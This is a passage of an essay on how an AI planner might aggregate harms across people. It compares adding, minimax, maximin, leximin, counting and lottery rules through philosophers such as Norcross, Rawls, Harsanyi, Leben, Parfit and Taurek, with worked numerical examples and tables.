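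1. Enough mild headaches are worse than one mild ankle sprain.
2. Enough mild sprains are worse than one broken ankle.
3. The misfortunes go on getting worse in this way until we reach something like a severe mutilation, and enough of those are worse than one death.
4. If "worse than" is transitive, so that it carries over from link to link, enough headaches are worse than one death.

One can break the chain by holding that death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Rules that add only harms of similar severity also break the chain, but in a different way. One can also deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross then imagines a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the legs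 are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the legs, and the death worse than the headaches, then whatever the driver chooses, another option is better, so a planner in that position has no single ranking to act on.

The general form of the argument has a gap. Norcross claims that for every misfortune short of the worst, there is a worse one that enough cases of the lesser can outweigh. This doesn't guarantee that the chain reaches death. Severity could climb from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and so on without reaching 1, the severity of death. Naming specific steps, such as sprains and broken ankles, closes the gap, but then each step has to be convincing.

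Norcross also argues that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, yet few people think it is wrong not to have one. Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that we can't name the people who die because of higher limits. In his example, a governor kills the last survivors of a disaster in New York, which would be equally wrong whether the governor listed their names first or bombed them without finding out who they were. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument rests on a false assumption and that the analogy he draws is dubious.

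Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a shorter argument from risk. Most people would rather one person died than that five million people each ran a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. Yet people seem to accept a risk of that size to get rid of a headache, as when they drive to the shop for painkillers. Together, these judgements imply that five million headaches are worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as if it were zero and exaggerate an unfamiliar one, such as a leak of poisonous gas, so the two judgements don't concern the same perceived risk. This explains the judgements but doesn't settle what a planner should do. A planner that uses the true probability in both cases, and still counts a headache as worse than the risk of the drive, has to count five million headaches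 as worse than five deaths.

### Before and after anyone knows who loses

Fried uses the point about risk to argue against contractualists. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people get it, about ten will die. Beforehand, each person can reasonably accept the tiny risk in return for protection. But someone who knew she would be one of the ten would reject the vaccine.

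If her foresight counts, almost any useful activity is ruled out, because nearly everything we do kills somebody eventually. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this. If her foresight doesn't count, people will accept whatever gives them the best prospects. When risks fall evenly, that is roughly the policy with the best total, so contractualists end up adding.

Scanlon's own examples seem to support this. He would cut off the match to help Jones, but he would allow a company to build transmission towers for better reception even if some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. The builders must take adequate precautions, and the workers must consent to the risk. Fried thinks the difference is that Jones's suffering is certain and the workers' injuries are not. But certainty depends on how we describe the case, because an injury may be very unlikely for any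 one worker and close to certain for the project as a whole.

Fried limits the argument to socially useful conduct that risks bodily harm. When some people face much greater risks than others from the start, she accepts that letting them object is a real alternative to adding, though she thinks such cases are uncommon. Her argument is therefore strongest for a planner that spreads small risks over many people it can't tell apart, and much weaker for action A, where the planner knows which party will lose 0.6.

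### Billy's organs

The usual counterexample to adding up welfare is a case in which a hospital could save five patients by taking the organs of a healthy passer-by, whom Beckers and colleagues call Billy. If each death counts as a harm of 1 and each rescue as a benefit of 1, compared with leaving everyone alone, then taking Billy's organs has a net harm of 1 − 5 = −4. It is therefore the better choice under the mean rule.

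Beckers and colleagues still add up the harms, but they measure each one against a default in which Billy and the five patients stay in their current state of health. Taking the organs then harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. Because harm scores never go below zero, saving the five patients can't offset the harm to Billy.

This works only if "current state of health" includes the patients dying of their illnesses. In the two-treatments example, the same authors set the default to being cured. If they did that here, leaving Billy alone would harm all five patients, because they would have lived if the hospital had taken his organs. The total harm would be 5 if the hospital spared him and 1 if it killed him. There is a good reason to treat the cases differently, since patients can expect an available drug but not a stranger's heart. But this is a moral judgement about what the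 patients can claim, and the planner's designer has to make it before adding up the harms.

Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating Billy as a group of one and adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the average across everyone by more than a set margin. This can spare him even if the default is being cured. If he is killed, his harm is 1 and the overall average is 1/6. If he is spared, each patient's harm is 1 and the overall average is 5/6. With a margin of 0.5, only killing him triggers the penalty, and any penalty above 4 protects him.

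Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives a reason for the judgement itself. He considers a milder case from Derek Parfit, in which giving White an organ would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon argues that if a principle let people demand organs whenever they would benefit more than the donor, nobody could count on keeping their own organs. White couldn't count on keeping the new one either, because someone with a stronger claim might come along. This weakens White's reason for objecting to a principle that lets Grey refuse, and Scanlon thinks the weakened reason is insufficient, though he allows that others may disagree.

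Scanlon weighs what each person might gain or lose in either role, which brings him fairly close to Harsanyi's chooser. But he is judging a general principle, while the hospital's sum covers a single operation. If the planner instead scored the policy of taking organs, the total would include the security lost by everyone who might one day be in Billy's position, and might therefore come out against taking his organs.

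## What does protecting the worst-off cost, and what is the case for it?

A planner that adds up harms will take nearly everything from one party if the others gain enough. Under the minimax-harm and maximin-welfare rules, the choice depends on how a single party fares instead of on the total. AI researchers have called both rules Rawlsian, after John Rawls.

The minimax-harm and maximin-welfare rules can protect different parties. Suppose X has 10 and Y has 2, and the planner must take either 3 from X or 2 from Y. Under the minimax-harm rule, the planner takes 2 from Y because that is the smaller loss, though it leaves Y with nothing. Under the maximin-welfare rule, the planner takes 3 from X, who still has 7.

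The two rules select the same action whenever all parties start at the same level, because the party that loses the most also ends up lowest. If all five parties in the four-action example start at 1, both rules select B. If the first party starts at 2 and the others at 1, the lowest level is 0.9 under A and B, 0.5 under D and 1 under C. The maximin-welfare rule therefore selects C, the action that came last on both the mean and the largest harm. C takes 0.9 from the first party but leaves it with 1.1, which is still more than any other party has.

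George and colleagues call the minimax-harm rule Rawlsian, while Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the word for the maximin-welfare rule. Their version multiplies each agent's expected return by a caring coefficient before finding the lowest, so raising a coefficient can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose two agents have expected returns of 10 and 8. With equal coefficients, the acting agent protects the second. If the designer doubles the second agent's coefficient to give it more protection, its weighted return becomes 16, and the acting agent protects the first instead. If the returns are −10 and −8, doubling the second coefficient gives −16, and the second agent gets the extra protection intended. The formula therefore works as intended only if returns are negative, as in the doll example, or if agents that should get more protection have lower coefficients.

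### Choosing without knowing who you will be

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people in an "original position", choosing the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their wealth, talents and place in it. He thought they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom by choosing principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

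Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, restates this as a game in which a "Dæmon" designs a world and an "Angel" then chooses which inhabitant the Dæmon will become. The Angel always picks the worst position, so the Dæmon's best strategy is to raise the lowest utility or, if the game is about suffering, to reduce the greatest disutility.

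If the numbers in the second version are harm scores, the game produces the minimax-harm rule. But someone who doesn't know who they will be has little reason to care about losses in themselves. They would rather be X after losing 3 than Y after losing 2, because X still has 7 and Y has nothing left. The veil of ignorance therefore supports the maximin-welfare rule.

The minimax-harm rule needs a different argument, and Scanlon's idea of comparing individual complaints comes closer to providing one. Suppose one option leaves X at 40 and Y at 42, while another leaves X at 80 and Y at 39. The maximin-welfare rule selects the first option, so X loses 40 to spare Y a loss of 3. If the strength of a person's complaint against an option depends on how much better off they would be under the other, X's complaint against the first option is much stronger than Y's against the second. The minimax-harm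 rule, with each option as the baseline for the other, selects the second option because the complaint against it is weaker.

### What the principle was for

Rawls used maximin to derive the difference principle, which applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economic system. He did not propose maximin as a rule for single actions. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and it has lower priority than equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls measures people's positions by their expected share of "primary goods", such as income, wealth and opportunities, which are useful whatever someone wants from life.

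A robot in a supermarket aisle usually has much less information than this. It may be able to predict who will wait longest at the checkout, but not who is worst off in Rawls's sense, since the person who waits longest might be the richest in the shop.

Nor did Rawls think that maximin was a good rule for every uncertain choice. He thought it suited the original position because of three features:

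- The people choosing have no reliable way of estimating how likely they are to end up in each position.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* disputes the last two. Taken literally, they describe someone with a single target, like a climber who needs one pair of nailed boots to reach a mountain-top and has no use for anything less. People don't usually want income or opportunities in that way, because more still has some value, just as a second coat is worth something even though it's worth less than the first.

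The first feature is contentious too. In *Minimizing Maximin*, Hubin describes choosing without probabilities as perhaps the most controversial area of decision theory. Rawls held that not knowing your position gives you no grounds for treating every position as equally likely. Harsanyi's impartial chooser makes that assumption, and so chooses by the average.

### Harsanyi's two patients

Harsanyi objected in 1975 that people who follow maximin must act as though the worst possible outcome were bound to happen. Suppose you live in New York and can have either a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. If you followed maximin, you would stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

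His other objection is that the rule can impose large losses on many people for a tiny gain to the worst-off. Suppose one policy leaves one person at 2 and a thousand people at 10, while another leaves the one at 2.01 and the thousand at 2.02. Maximin selects the second, which makes each of the thousand nearly 8 worse off to give one person 0.01 more. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them would expect about 9.99 under the first policy and 2.02 under the second.

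Harsanyi also described two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few more months from the drug. Harsanyi took the difference principle to mean that the cancer patient should get the drug because he is worse off.

Rawls answered that maximin is not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. He had also admitted that it seems strange that whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. But he thought such choices would hardly ever come up in a society with equal liberties and open opportunities, because a large gain at the top would also make a real difference at the bottom.

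Harsanyi replied that his examples did not depend on scale. A country dividing its health budget could face the same choice as the doctor, so a principle that gives the wrong answer for two patients would also be wrong for two million.

Even if Rawls is right about institutions, his answer gives little support for building maximin into a planner. A planner makes the small-scale decisions that he set aside, and its available actions may not benefit or harm the best-off and worst-off parties together. It also often has usable estimates of the probabilities. The argument for maximin is most convincing when those estimates are poor, the worst outcome is something like death, and the safe action is good enough for everyone. It is much less convincing when a warehouse robot is choosing which workers to delay by half a minute.

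### When the lowest levels are equal

The maximin-welfare rule's choice of C is odd. Suppose the planner could also take action E, which leaves everyone where they started, with the first party at 2 and the others at 1. The rule ranks C and E equally because the lowest level is 1 under both, even though C takes 0.9 from the first party and gives nothing to anyone.

The minimax-harm rule has the same problem with harms below the largest. Suppose action F takes 0.6 from each of the five parties. The rule ranks F equal to A, which takes 0.6 from one party and 0.1 from another and helps the other three.

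Leximin deals with these ties. It puts the levels under each action in order from lowest to highest, then compares the two lists one place at a time until it finds a difference:

| Action | First party's level | Other parties' levels | Levels in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 |
| E | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |

The first four places are equal and the fifth is higher under E, so leximin selects E. We can do the same with harm scores by starting with the largest harm. The largest harm is 0.6 under both A and F, but the next-largest is 0.1 under A and 0.6 under F, so leximin selects A.

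Ties like these could be common, because the worst-off party is often someone the planner can't help. Suppose a sixth person in the building has a welfare level of 0.5 whatever the robot does. None of the actions A to D takes anybody below 0.5, so the lowest level is 0.5 under all four, and the plain maximin-welfare rule can't choose between them. Leximin makes the same choice as it would without the sixth person, because that person's level never changes.

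Leximin also leads to a different choice between Harsanyi's patients. If the planner measures welfare by how long each patient has left to live, the lowest level is zero whichever patient gets the drug, because the other dies now. The planner then compares decades of life for the healthy patient with a few months for the other, and gives the drug to the healthy patient. To reach Harsanyi's verdict, the planner would have to decide who is worse off before treatment and then do the best it can for that person.

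Leximin breaks ties, but it still lets a tiny gain to the worst-off party decide the choice. *Yet another response to the Repugnant Conclusion*, an essay that applies leximin to population ethics, also calls the view "strict prioritarianism" because it puts the worse-off first in every comparison. If one action leaves the worst-off party at 2.01 and another leaves it at 2, leximin chooses the first without considering anyone else. If the planner's estimates are accurate only to within 0.05, that choice depends on measurement error.

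Cousins expresses this extreme priority as the condition that taking from a better-off group to help a worse-off one must be an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. If X is at 10 and Y is at 2, taking 5 from X must be worthwhile even if only 0.005 reaches Y. Strictly speaking, leximin meets this condition and plain maximin doesn't, because a transfer between two groups that are both above the bottom leaves the lowest level unchanged.

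Philosophers have also tried to derive maximin from weaker conditions about balancing equality against efficiency. Barrett (2020) argues that every existing proof of this kind fails, because any reasonable conception of equality must have a certain formal property, and the conditions in each proof can't all be true once that property is added. This doesn't affect the argument from the veil of ignorance, but it means that caring about both equality and efficiency doesn't commit someone to maximin.

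### A car that protects the lowest chance of survival

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed using maximin in a planner in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm is for crashes in which a self-driving car must put either its passengers or pedestrians in danger. It takes over Rawls's assumption that self-interested people in the original position would use maximin, and applies it to each person's chance of survival. The steps are:

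1. List the people at risk and the actions open to the car.
2. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each action.
3. Find the lowest chance under each action, and choose the action for which it is highest.
4. If actions tie, "mask" the tied value, which means leaving it out, and compare the lowest chances that remain.
5. If the actions are still tied when only one value is left, choose between them at random.

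The last two steps are Leben's additions to Rawls. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with made-up probabilities. Four pedestrians step out in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake, in which case it will still hit them, or swerve into a wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
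|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | **0.05** | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | **1.03** |

The algorithm brakes because the pedestrians' 0.05 chance of surviving the car is higher than the passenger's 0.01 chance of surviving the wall. Braking causes nearly three more deaths on average than swerving. The algorithm would still brake if there were a hundred pedestrians, when the expected deaths would be about 95 for braking and 2 for swerving. If the two survival chances were swapped, it would swerve. Small changes in the estimates can therefore reverse the decision, while a rule that minimised expected deaths would swerve in all of these cases.

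Philosophical Disquisitions also discusses a strange incentive this creates. The person with the lowest chance of survival has an advantage, so people have a reason not to protect themselves. Suppose the passenger buys a better airbag, which raises their chance of surviving the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest chance of survival is now higher if the car swerves, so the car swerves, and the passenger's chance falls from 0.99 to 0.06. The airbag is probably still worth having, because crashes like this are rare and it helps in all the others.

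The masking step can matter just as much. Suppose a car will hit five people if it goes straight on and one if it swerves. Anyone it hits has a 0.05 chance of survival, and everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance is 0.05 either way. If masking removes every 0.05 from the comparison, as the description of the steps suggests, only 0.99 is left for both actions, and the car chooses at random. Leximin would remove only one 0.05 for each action. The next-lowest chance would be 0.05 for going straight on and 0.99 for swerving, so the car would swerve and hit one person instead of five.

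A self-interested person behind the veil would want the car to swerve as well. If they had an equal chance of being any of the six, their chance of survival would be about 83% if it swerved and 21% if it went straight.

### Does a crash resemble the original position?

Leben gives two replies to the objection that the algorithm lets more people die. The first is that any moral rule will have some counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently. This is probably true, but some of those results are worse than others. The second is that braking might look better to people who really didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian.

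That second reply depends on their refusing to use probabilities. Suppose a car can swerve and leave each of a thousand people with a 5% chance of survival, or brake and leave one of them with a 4.9% chance and the rest with a 99% chance. The algorithm swerves. Someone who might be any of the thousand has a 5% chance of survival if the car swerves and almost 99% if it brakes. They would prefer swerving only if they ignored how unlikely they are to be the one person.

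Expected utility theory rules out this preference through a condition called continuity. When A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C must be better than B if the chance of C is small enough. Most people's behaviour fits this condition, since they'll cross a road to buy something they want even though they might be run over. A chooser who follows maximin would refuse the gamble however small the chance of C.

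The algorithm uses a probability of survival for each person, so it assumes that the car can estimate the risks of a crash within a second or so. Yet it also assumes that the people affected can't estimate their chance of being in each position. This ignorance is part of the set-up in the original position, but the car can count how many people are in each position.

The people behind the veil are also choosing something different. Being alive could well count as a primary good, since almost any plan depends on it, but it's less clear that a 5% chance of being alive does. If survival itself is the good, they are choosing between gambles on it, and we need a reason for maximising the lowest chance of survival instead of the expected number of survivors.

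Another objection to the algorithm is that survival isn't all that matters. A child who survives usually has more years to live than an elderly person. Leben accepts that quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments, could replace survival chances. The car would then need to know everyone's age and health before the crash. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that people might have to carry devices that transmitted this information, with serious social harms.

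Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, defends maximin differently, arguing that morality evolved to get self-interested creatures to cooperate, so we should judge moral principles by how well they promote cooperation. On his account, maximin does this best, while rival principles often lead to uncooperative results.

The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners get two years each if both stay silent and five each if both inform on each other. If only one informs, he goes free and the other gets ten. Each is better off informing whatever the other does, so both end up with five years. Under maximin, both should stay silent, because the worst sentence is then only two years. Averaging gives the same result, because the average sentence is two years if both stay silent and five otherwise.

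Averaging and maximin recommend different choices if we change the prison sentences. Suppose a lone informer still goes free, but his partner gets three years, and both get two and a half if both inform. Each is still better off informing. The average sentence is now lowest, at a year and a half, when just one of them informs, while maximin still recommends silence. Cases like this support Leben, because the prisoner who gets three years has little reason to go along with the plan that minimizes the average.

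This is harder to apply to crashes. Prisoners can refuse to cooperate if they expect to be the one who loses out, but a pedestrian in the path of a car has no such choice. People could refuse to accept self-driving cars in general, but they would be judging a policy before they knew who would be in a crash, and it would then be hard to justify a policy that let more people die.

### The price of fairness

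How much total welfare can protecting the worst-off cost? Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave a general answer in *The price of fairness* (2011). They define the price as the share of the greatest possible total that a planner gives up by choosing the fair allocation:

(greatest total utility − total utility under the fair rule) / greatest total utility.

For max-min fairness, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible and then the next-lowest, they prove that the price for n parties is at most

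1 − 4n / (n + 1)².

The bound is 11% for two parties, 44% for five, 67% for ten and 96% for a hundred. It requires that utilities are never negative and that every party would get the same maximum utility if the planner favoured that party alone. The set of possible allocations must also be convex, meaning that the planner can mix any two of them, for instance by dividing its time between them.

A case with five parties shows where the 44% comes from. A machine has three settings. The first serves parties 1, 2 and 3 together, the second serves only party 4, and the third serves only party 5. An hour of service is worth 1 to each party. Running the first setting for the whole hour gives a total of 3, but parties 4 and 5 get nothing. To make the lowest share as large as possible, the planner must run each setting for twenty minutes. Each party then gets 1/3, for a total of 5/3, which is 44%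 less than 3.

The machine spends two-thirds of its time serving one party when it could be serving three. The loss can be much larger with more parties. If fifty people out of a hundred can share one setting and the other fifty each need their own, the fair planner has to divide the hour between fifty-one settings. Each person gets just over a minute, and the total falls from 50 person-hours to about 2.

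The bound is for the worst case, so protecting the worst-off may reduce the total by much less in practice. It doesn't reduce the total at all if every setting serves exactly one party, because the total is then 1 however the planner divides the hour.

A planner that must commit to one action can lose a larger share of total welfare than the bound allows, because it can't mix actions. Suppose two parties can get welfare of (1, 0.01), (0.01, 1) or (0.02, 0.02). The maximin-welfare rule chooses the third option, which gives a total of 0.04 instead of 1.01, a loss of 96% even with only two parties. If the planner could alternate between the first two options, each party would get an average of 0.505, and no total welfare would be lost. A planner that repeatedly serves the same parties may therefore protect the worst-off with little or no loss of total welfare by favoring each party in turn.

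The price of fairness applies to levels of utility, so we can't use it directly on harm scores, which may be negative, but we can still compare totals. In the four-action example, choosing B instead of A reduces the largest harm from 0.6 to 0.1 but turns a total benefit of 0.4 into a total harm of 0.5. The first party is better off by 0.5, the second is unaffected, and the other three are worse off by a combined 1.4.

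## What does counting the helped and the harmed leave out?

A planner could also choose A over B because three parties do better under A and one does better under B, regardless of how much each gains or loses.

When a planner counts against a baseline in the four-action example, the fewest-harmed rule selects C, which does the gravest single harm, while maximizing the number helped or minimizing harmed minus helped selects A. With more parties, all three rules can disagree. Suppose ten people work near a robot that has these actions:

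| Action | Harmed | Helped | Unaffected | Harmed minus helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | **0** | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| H | 4 | **6** | 0 | −2 |
| J | 1 | 5 | 4 | **−4** |

The three rules disagree only because some actions leave some people neither better nor worse off. If every action made everyone at least slightly better or worse off, the number helped would be ten minus the number harmed, and the rules would rank the actions in the same order.

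This makes the choice of C rather fragile. C harms only one party because its other four scores are exactly zero. If a simulator scored each of those at 0.001, C would harm all five, and the fewest-harmed rule would select A.

Tiny benefits can distort the results of the other two rules. Suppose action K takes 0.9 from the first party and gives 0.01 to each of the other four. K helps four parties and harms one, so it ranks above A under both rules, although its total harm is more than twenty times its total benefit.

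### Signs and thresholds

Counting needs only the sign of each effect, so it avoids the problem of units. Doubling the first party's scores changed the mean rule's choice from A to D, but it changes none of the counts. A planner could do without a scale and ask people only whether an action would leave them better or worse off.

The counts ignore how much each agent is helped or harmed, so they often can't separate actions that differ a good deal. In George and colleagues' example of an agent caught between two others, braking and accelerating each harm one neighbour and help the other, so all three counts tie. George and colleagues could call accelerating the better choice only by looking at the sizes of the scores.

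A designer can exclude scores like 0.001 by counting only harms above a threshold. The table shows how many parties each action harms by more than the threshold.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | C |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | B |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B or D |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, B or D |

B goes from last place to first when the threshold reaches 0.1, and by 0.7 the rule excludes only C. We can't determine the right threshold from the scores.

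A threshold also brings back the problem of units, because 0.15 has to be about the same amount of harm for everyone. If we double the first party's scores, B's harm to that party rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and B ties with A and C at a threshold of 0.15 instead of winning. Harms below the threshold are also ignored, however many there are, so an action that does 0.14 of harm to each of a thousand people beats one that does 0.16 to a single person.

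### How poor are the poor?

Economists met the same difficulty when they measured poverty. The simplest measure is a headcount, the share of people whose incomes fall below a poverty line. The economist Amartya Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, derived a replacement from a set of conditions that included these two:

- Monotonicity: poverty must rise when a poor person's income falls.
- Transfer: poverty must rise when money moves from a poor person to someone richer.

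The headcount does not change when a poor person becomes poorer, and it can fall when income moves from a poorer person to a richer one. Suppose the poverty line is 100 and four people have incomes of 20, 60, 95 and 150, so three are poor. If the poorest person's income drops from 20 to 5, the headcount is still three. If instead 10 moves from the poorest person to the person with 95, their incomes become 10 and 105, and the headcount falls to two. By this measure poverty has fallen, although the poorest person has lost half their income and the total shortfall below the line has risen from 125 to 130.

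The headcount meets weaker versions of the conditions, as the World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out. These versions apply only when the number of poor people stays the same, and they allow the measure to remain unchanged. So most of the time the headcount is unaffected by what happens among the poor, but it moves in the wrong direction when somebody crosses the poverty line at a poorer person's expense.

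Sen's own measure adds up people's shortfalls, weighted by rank so that the poorest person's counts most. The later Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measures instead raise each shortfall to a power.

Both faults also arise when counting the harmed. The fewest-harmed rule would score C the same if C took 0.2 from the first party instead of 0.9. Once a robot has delayed a worker by a second, the count gives it no reason to avoid delaying her for an hour.

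The second fault is worse, because counting gives the planner a reason to add harm to someone it is already harming. In action A, moving the second party's 0.1 onto the first party changes their scores from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0. The total is the same, but the number harmed falls from two to one. Combining the harms in action B in the same way would replace a harm of 0.1 to each of five parties with a harm of 0.5 to one of them, reducing the count from five to one.

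Counting the harmed also affects which harms a planner repairs. Suppose one party stands to lose 0.5 and five others 0.1 each, and the planner can remove 0.5 of harm in total. Under the mean rule, every way of dividing that 0.5 among the parties is equally good. The minimax-harm rule requires the planner to use at least 0.4 of it on the party facing the large loss, but under the fewest-harmed rule the planner removes the five small losses and leaves the large one. A government that wants a lower poverty headcount has the same incentive to help the people just under the poverty line.

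### Letting the parties vote

Instead of counting against a baseline, a planner could compare actions two at a time and choose whichever one more parties prefer. Suppose three actions cause these harms:

| Action | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

X beats Y by two to one, because parties 1 and 2 lose less under X. Y beats Z with the support of parties 1 and 3, but Z beats X with the support of parties 2 and 3. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. Whichever action the planner chooses, a majority would prefer another. If the planner compares two actions and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the choice depends on the order of the comparisons. The mean and minimax-harm rules don't produce a cycle here. All three actions tie under both rules, because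 each has a mean harm of 2 and a largest harm of 3.

Cycles don't come only from counting heads. Chapman (2012), in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, discusses a rule that compares two options by asking who would lose most from each choice, and picks the option that avoids the larger loss. He gives an example with these levels of welfare:

| Option | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 10 | 2 |
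| Q | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| R | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The version of the minimax-harm rule that fits Scanlon's idea of comparing complaints takes each option in a pair as the baseline for the other. It works well enough with two options but can cycle with three. Q beats P because Harriet would lose 7 under P, while Tom would lose only 5 under Q. R beats Q because Tom would lose 7 under Q, while Dick and Harriet would lose 6 each under R. Yet P beats R, because Dick would lose 6 under R and Tom would lose only 2 under P.

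A fixed baseline removes the cycle under either rule. Each action then gets one number, and numbers can't be ranked in a circle. But the baseline now has a great deal of influence. If X is the baseline, Y's scores are (1, 1, −2) and Z's are (2, −1, −1), while X scores zero for everyone. Repeating this with the other two as baselines gives:

| Baseline | Fewest harmed | Most helped | Lowest harmed minus helped |
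|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Z | Z |
| Y | Y | X | X |
| Z | Z | Y | Y |

In this example, the fewest-harmed rule always selects the baseline, and the other two rules always select the action that beats the baseline in a vote. The choice of baseline therefore determines which action each rule selects.

A vote can also go against the option that saves the most people. *Rescue Cases, the Majority Rule, and the Greatest Number* (Werner, 2024) describes three sinking boats, one with three people aboard and two with two each. A rescuer can reach only one. She can go straight to the boat with three, or steer into fog, where she is equally likely to reach either of the other two. The four people on the smaller boats all prefer the fog, because it gives them a 50% chance of rescue instead of none, so they outvote the three. Compared with no rescue, going to the larger boat helps three people and steering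 into the fog helps two.

One could give the four less of a say because they are voting for only a chance of rescue. Werner doubts this is plausible, since the four have just as much to lose as the others.

### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that numbers matter even when all the harms are equal. Counting should be easiest to defend in that case, because harming the fewest people also does the least total harm. In his main example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to decide between David and the five, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on the other side.

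In one of his arguments, Taurek supposes that David owns the drug. David would do nothing wrong by taking it himself, and Taurek thinks somebody else may do for David what David may do for himself. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we may each give some priority to our own lives, but it doesn't follow that a third party with nothing to lose may give David's life the same priority.

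Taurek also asks for whom five deaths are worse than one. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and no one would lose five. Taurek would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they would be worth five times as much to him. He doesn't think about people this way, because what matters to him is what each loss means to the person who suffers it.

Parfit answers this with an example about headaches. Fifty minor headaches might be worse for one person than a single migraine, because they would involve more suffering. Parfit argues that the same reasoning applies when fifty people have one headache each. No one feels all fifty in that case, but a person who had all fifty would not feel them all at once either. Taurek could accept that there is more pain and still deny that this makes the outcome worse. That would imply that a million people in pain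 is no worse than one, and Parfit could find no one else who held this view, except perhaps C. S. Lewis.

The minimax-harm rule comes close to Taurek's position. If a death scores 1, the largest harm is 1 whether the planner saves David or the five, so the rule ranks the two choices equally. A designer who breaks the tie with leximin has decided that numbers count when harms are equal.

### Does equal treatment require counting?

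Parfit ends his reply by saying that we save the larger number because each person counts equally. Taurek thinks a coin toss better expresses equal concern, because it gives everyone the same chance.

Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm tried to show that Taurek's view leaves someone out. Suppose we can save either Al or Bob, and nothing favours either. Now suppose Cait is in danger too, and we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait. If we still treat the choice as a tie, Cait's presence has made no difference, though her life is worth as much as the others'. To give her life weight, we must let her presence break the tie.

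*Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) compares this with voting. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Two of these are anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who casts which vote, and positive responsiveness, meaning that one person's change of mind is enough to break a tie. Kamm and Scanlon's argument relies on responsiveness, but Muñoz argues that equality requires only anonymity. Under a unanimity rule, one extra vote may not break a tie, yet everyone has the same veto. He thinks Taurek's view treats people equally in this way.

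The fewest-harmed rule is also like a unanimity rule when the baseline is an available action. It replaces the baseline only with an action that harms nobody, so any party can veto a change. Muñoz notes the usual objection that unanimity favours the status quo.

Kamm has another argument:

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, because it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone else.
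2. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Al alone.
3. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Al.

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second step. The argument requires the two deaths to be interchangeable, but they are bad for different people, so they may not be interchangeable even if neither is worse. A planner that gives each outcome a single number can't reject the step on these grounds. If it gives saving Bob the same number as saving Al, and gives saving both Bob and Cait a higher number than saving Bob alone, it must rank saving Bob and Cait above saving Al.

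Muñoz rejects Taurek's conclusion as "extreme, bordering on incredible", but he suspects that no neutral argument can refute it. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying of his own attempt that he was under no illusion that he had solved the problem.

### Weighted lotteries

A compromise is to hold a lottery in which each group's chance is proportional to its size. For David and the five, the options compare like this:

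| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 1.67 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |

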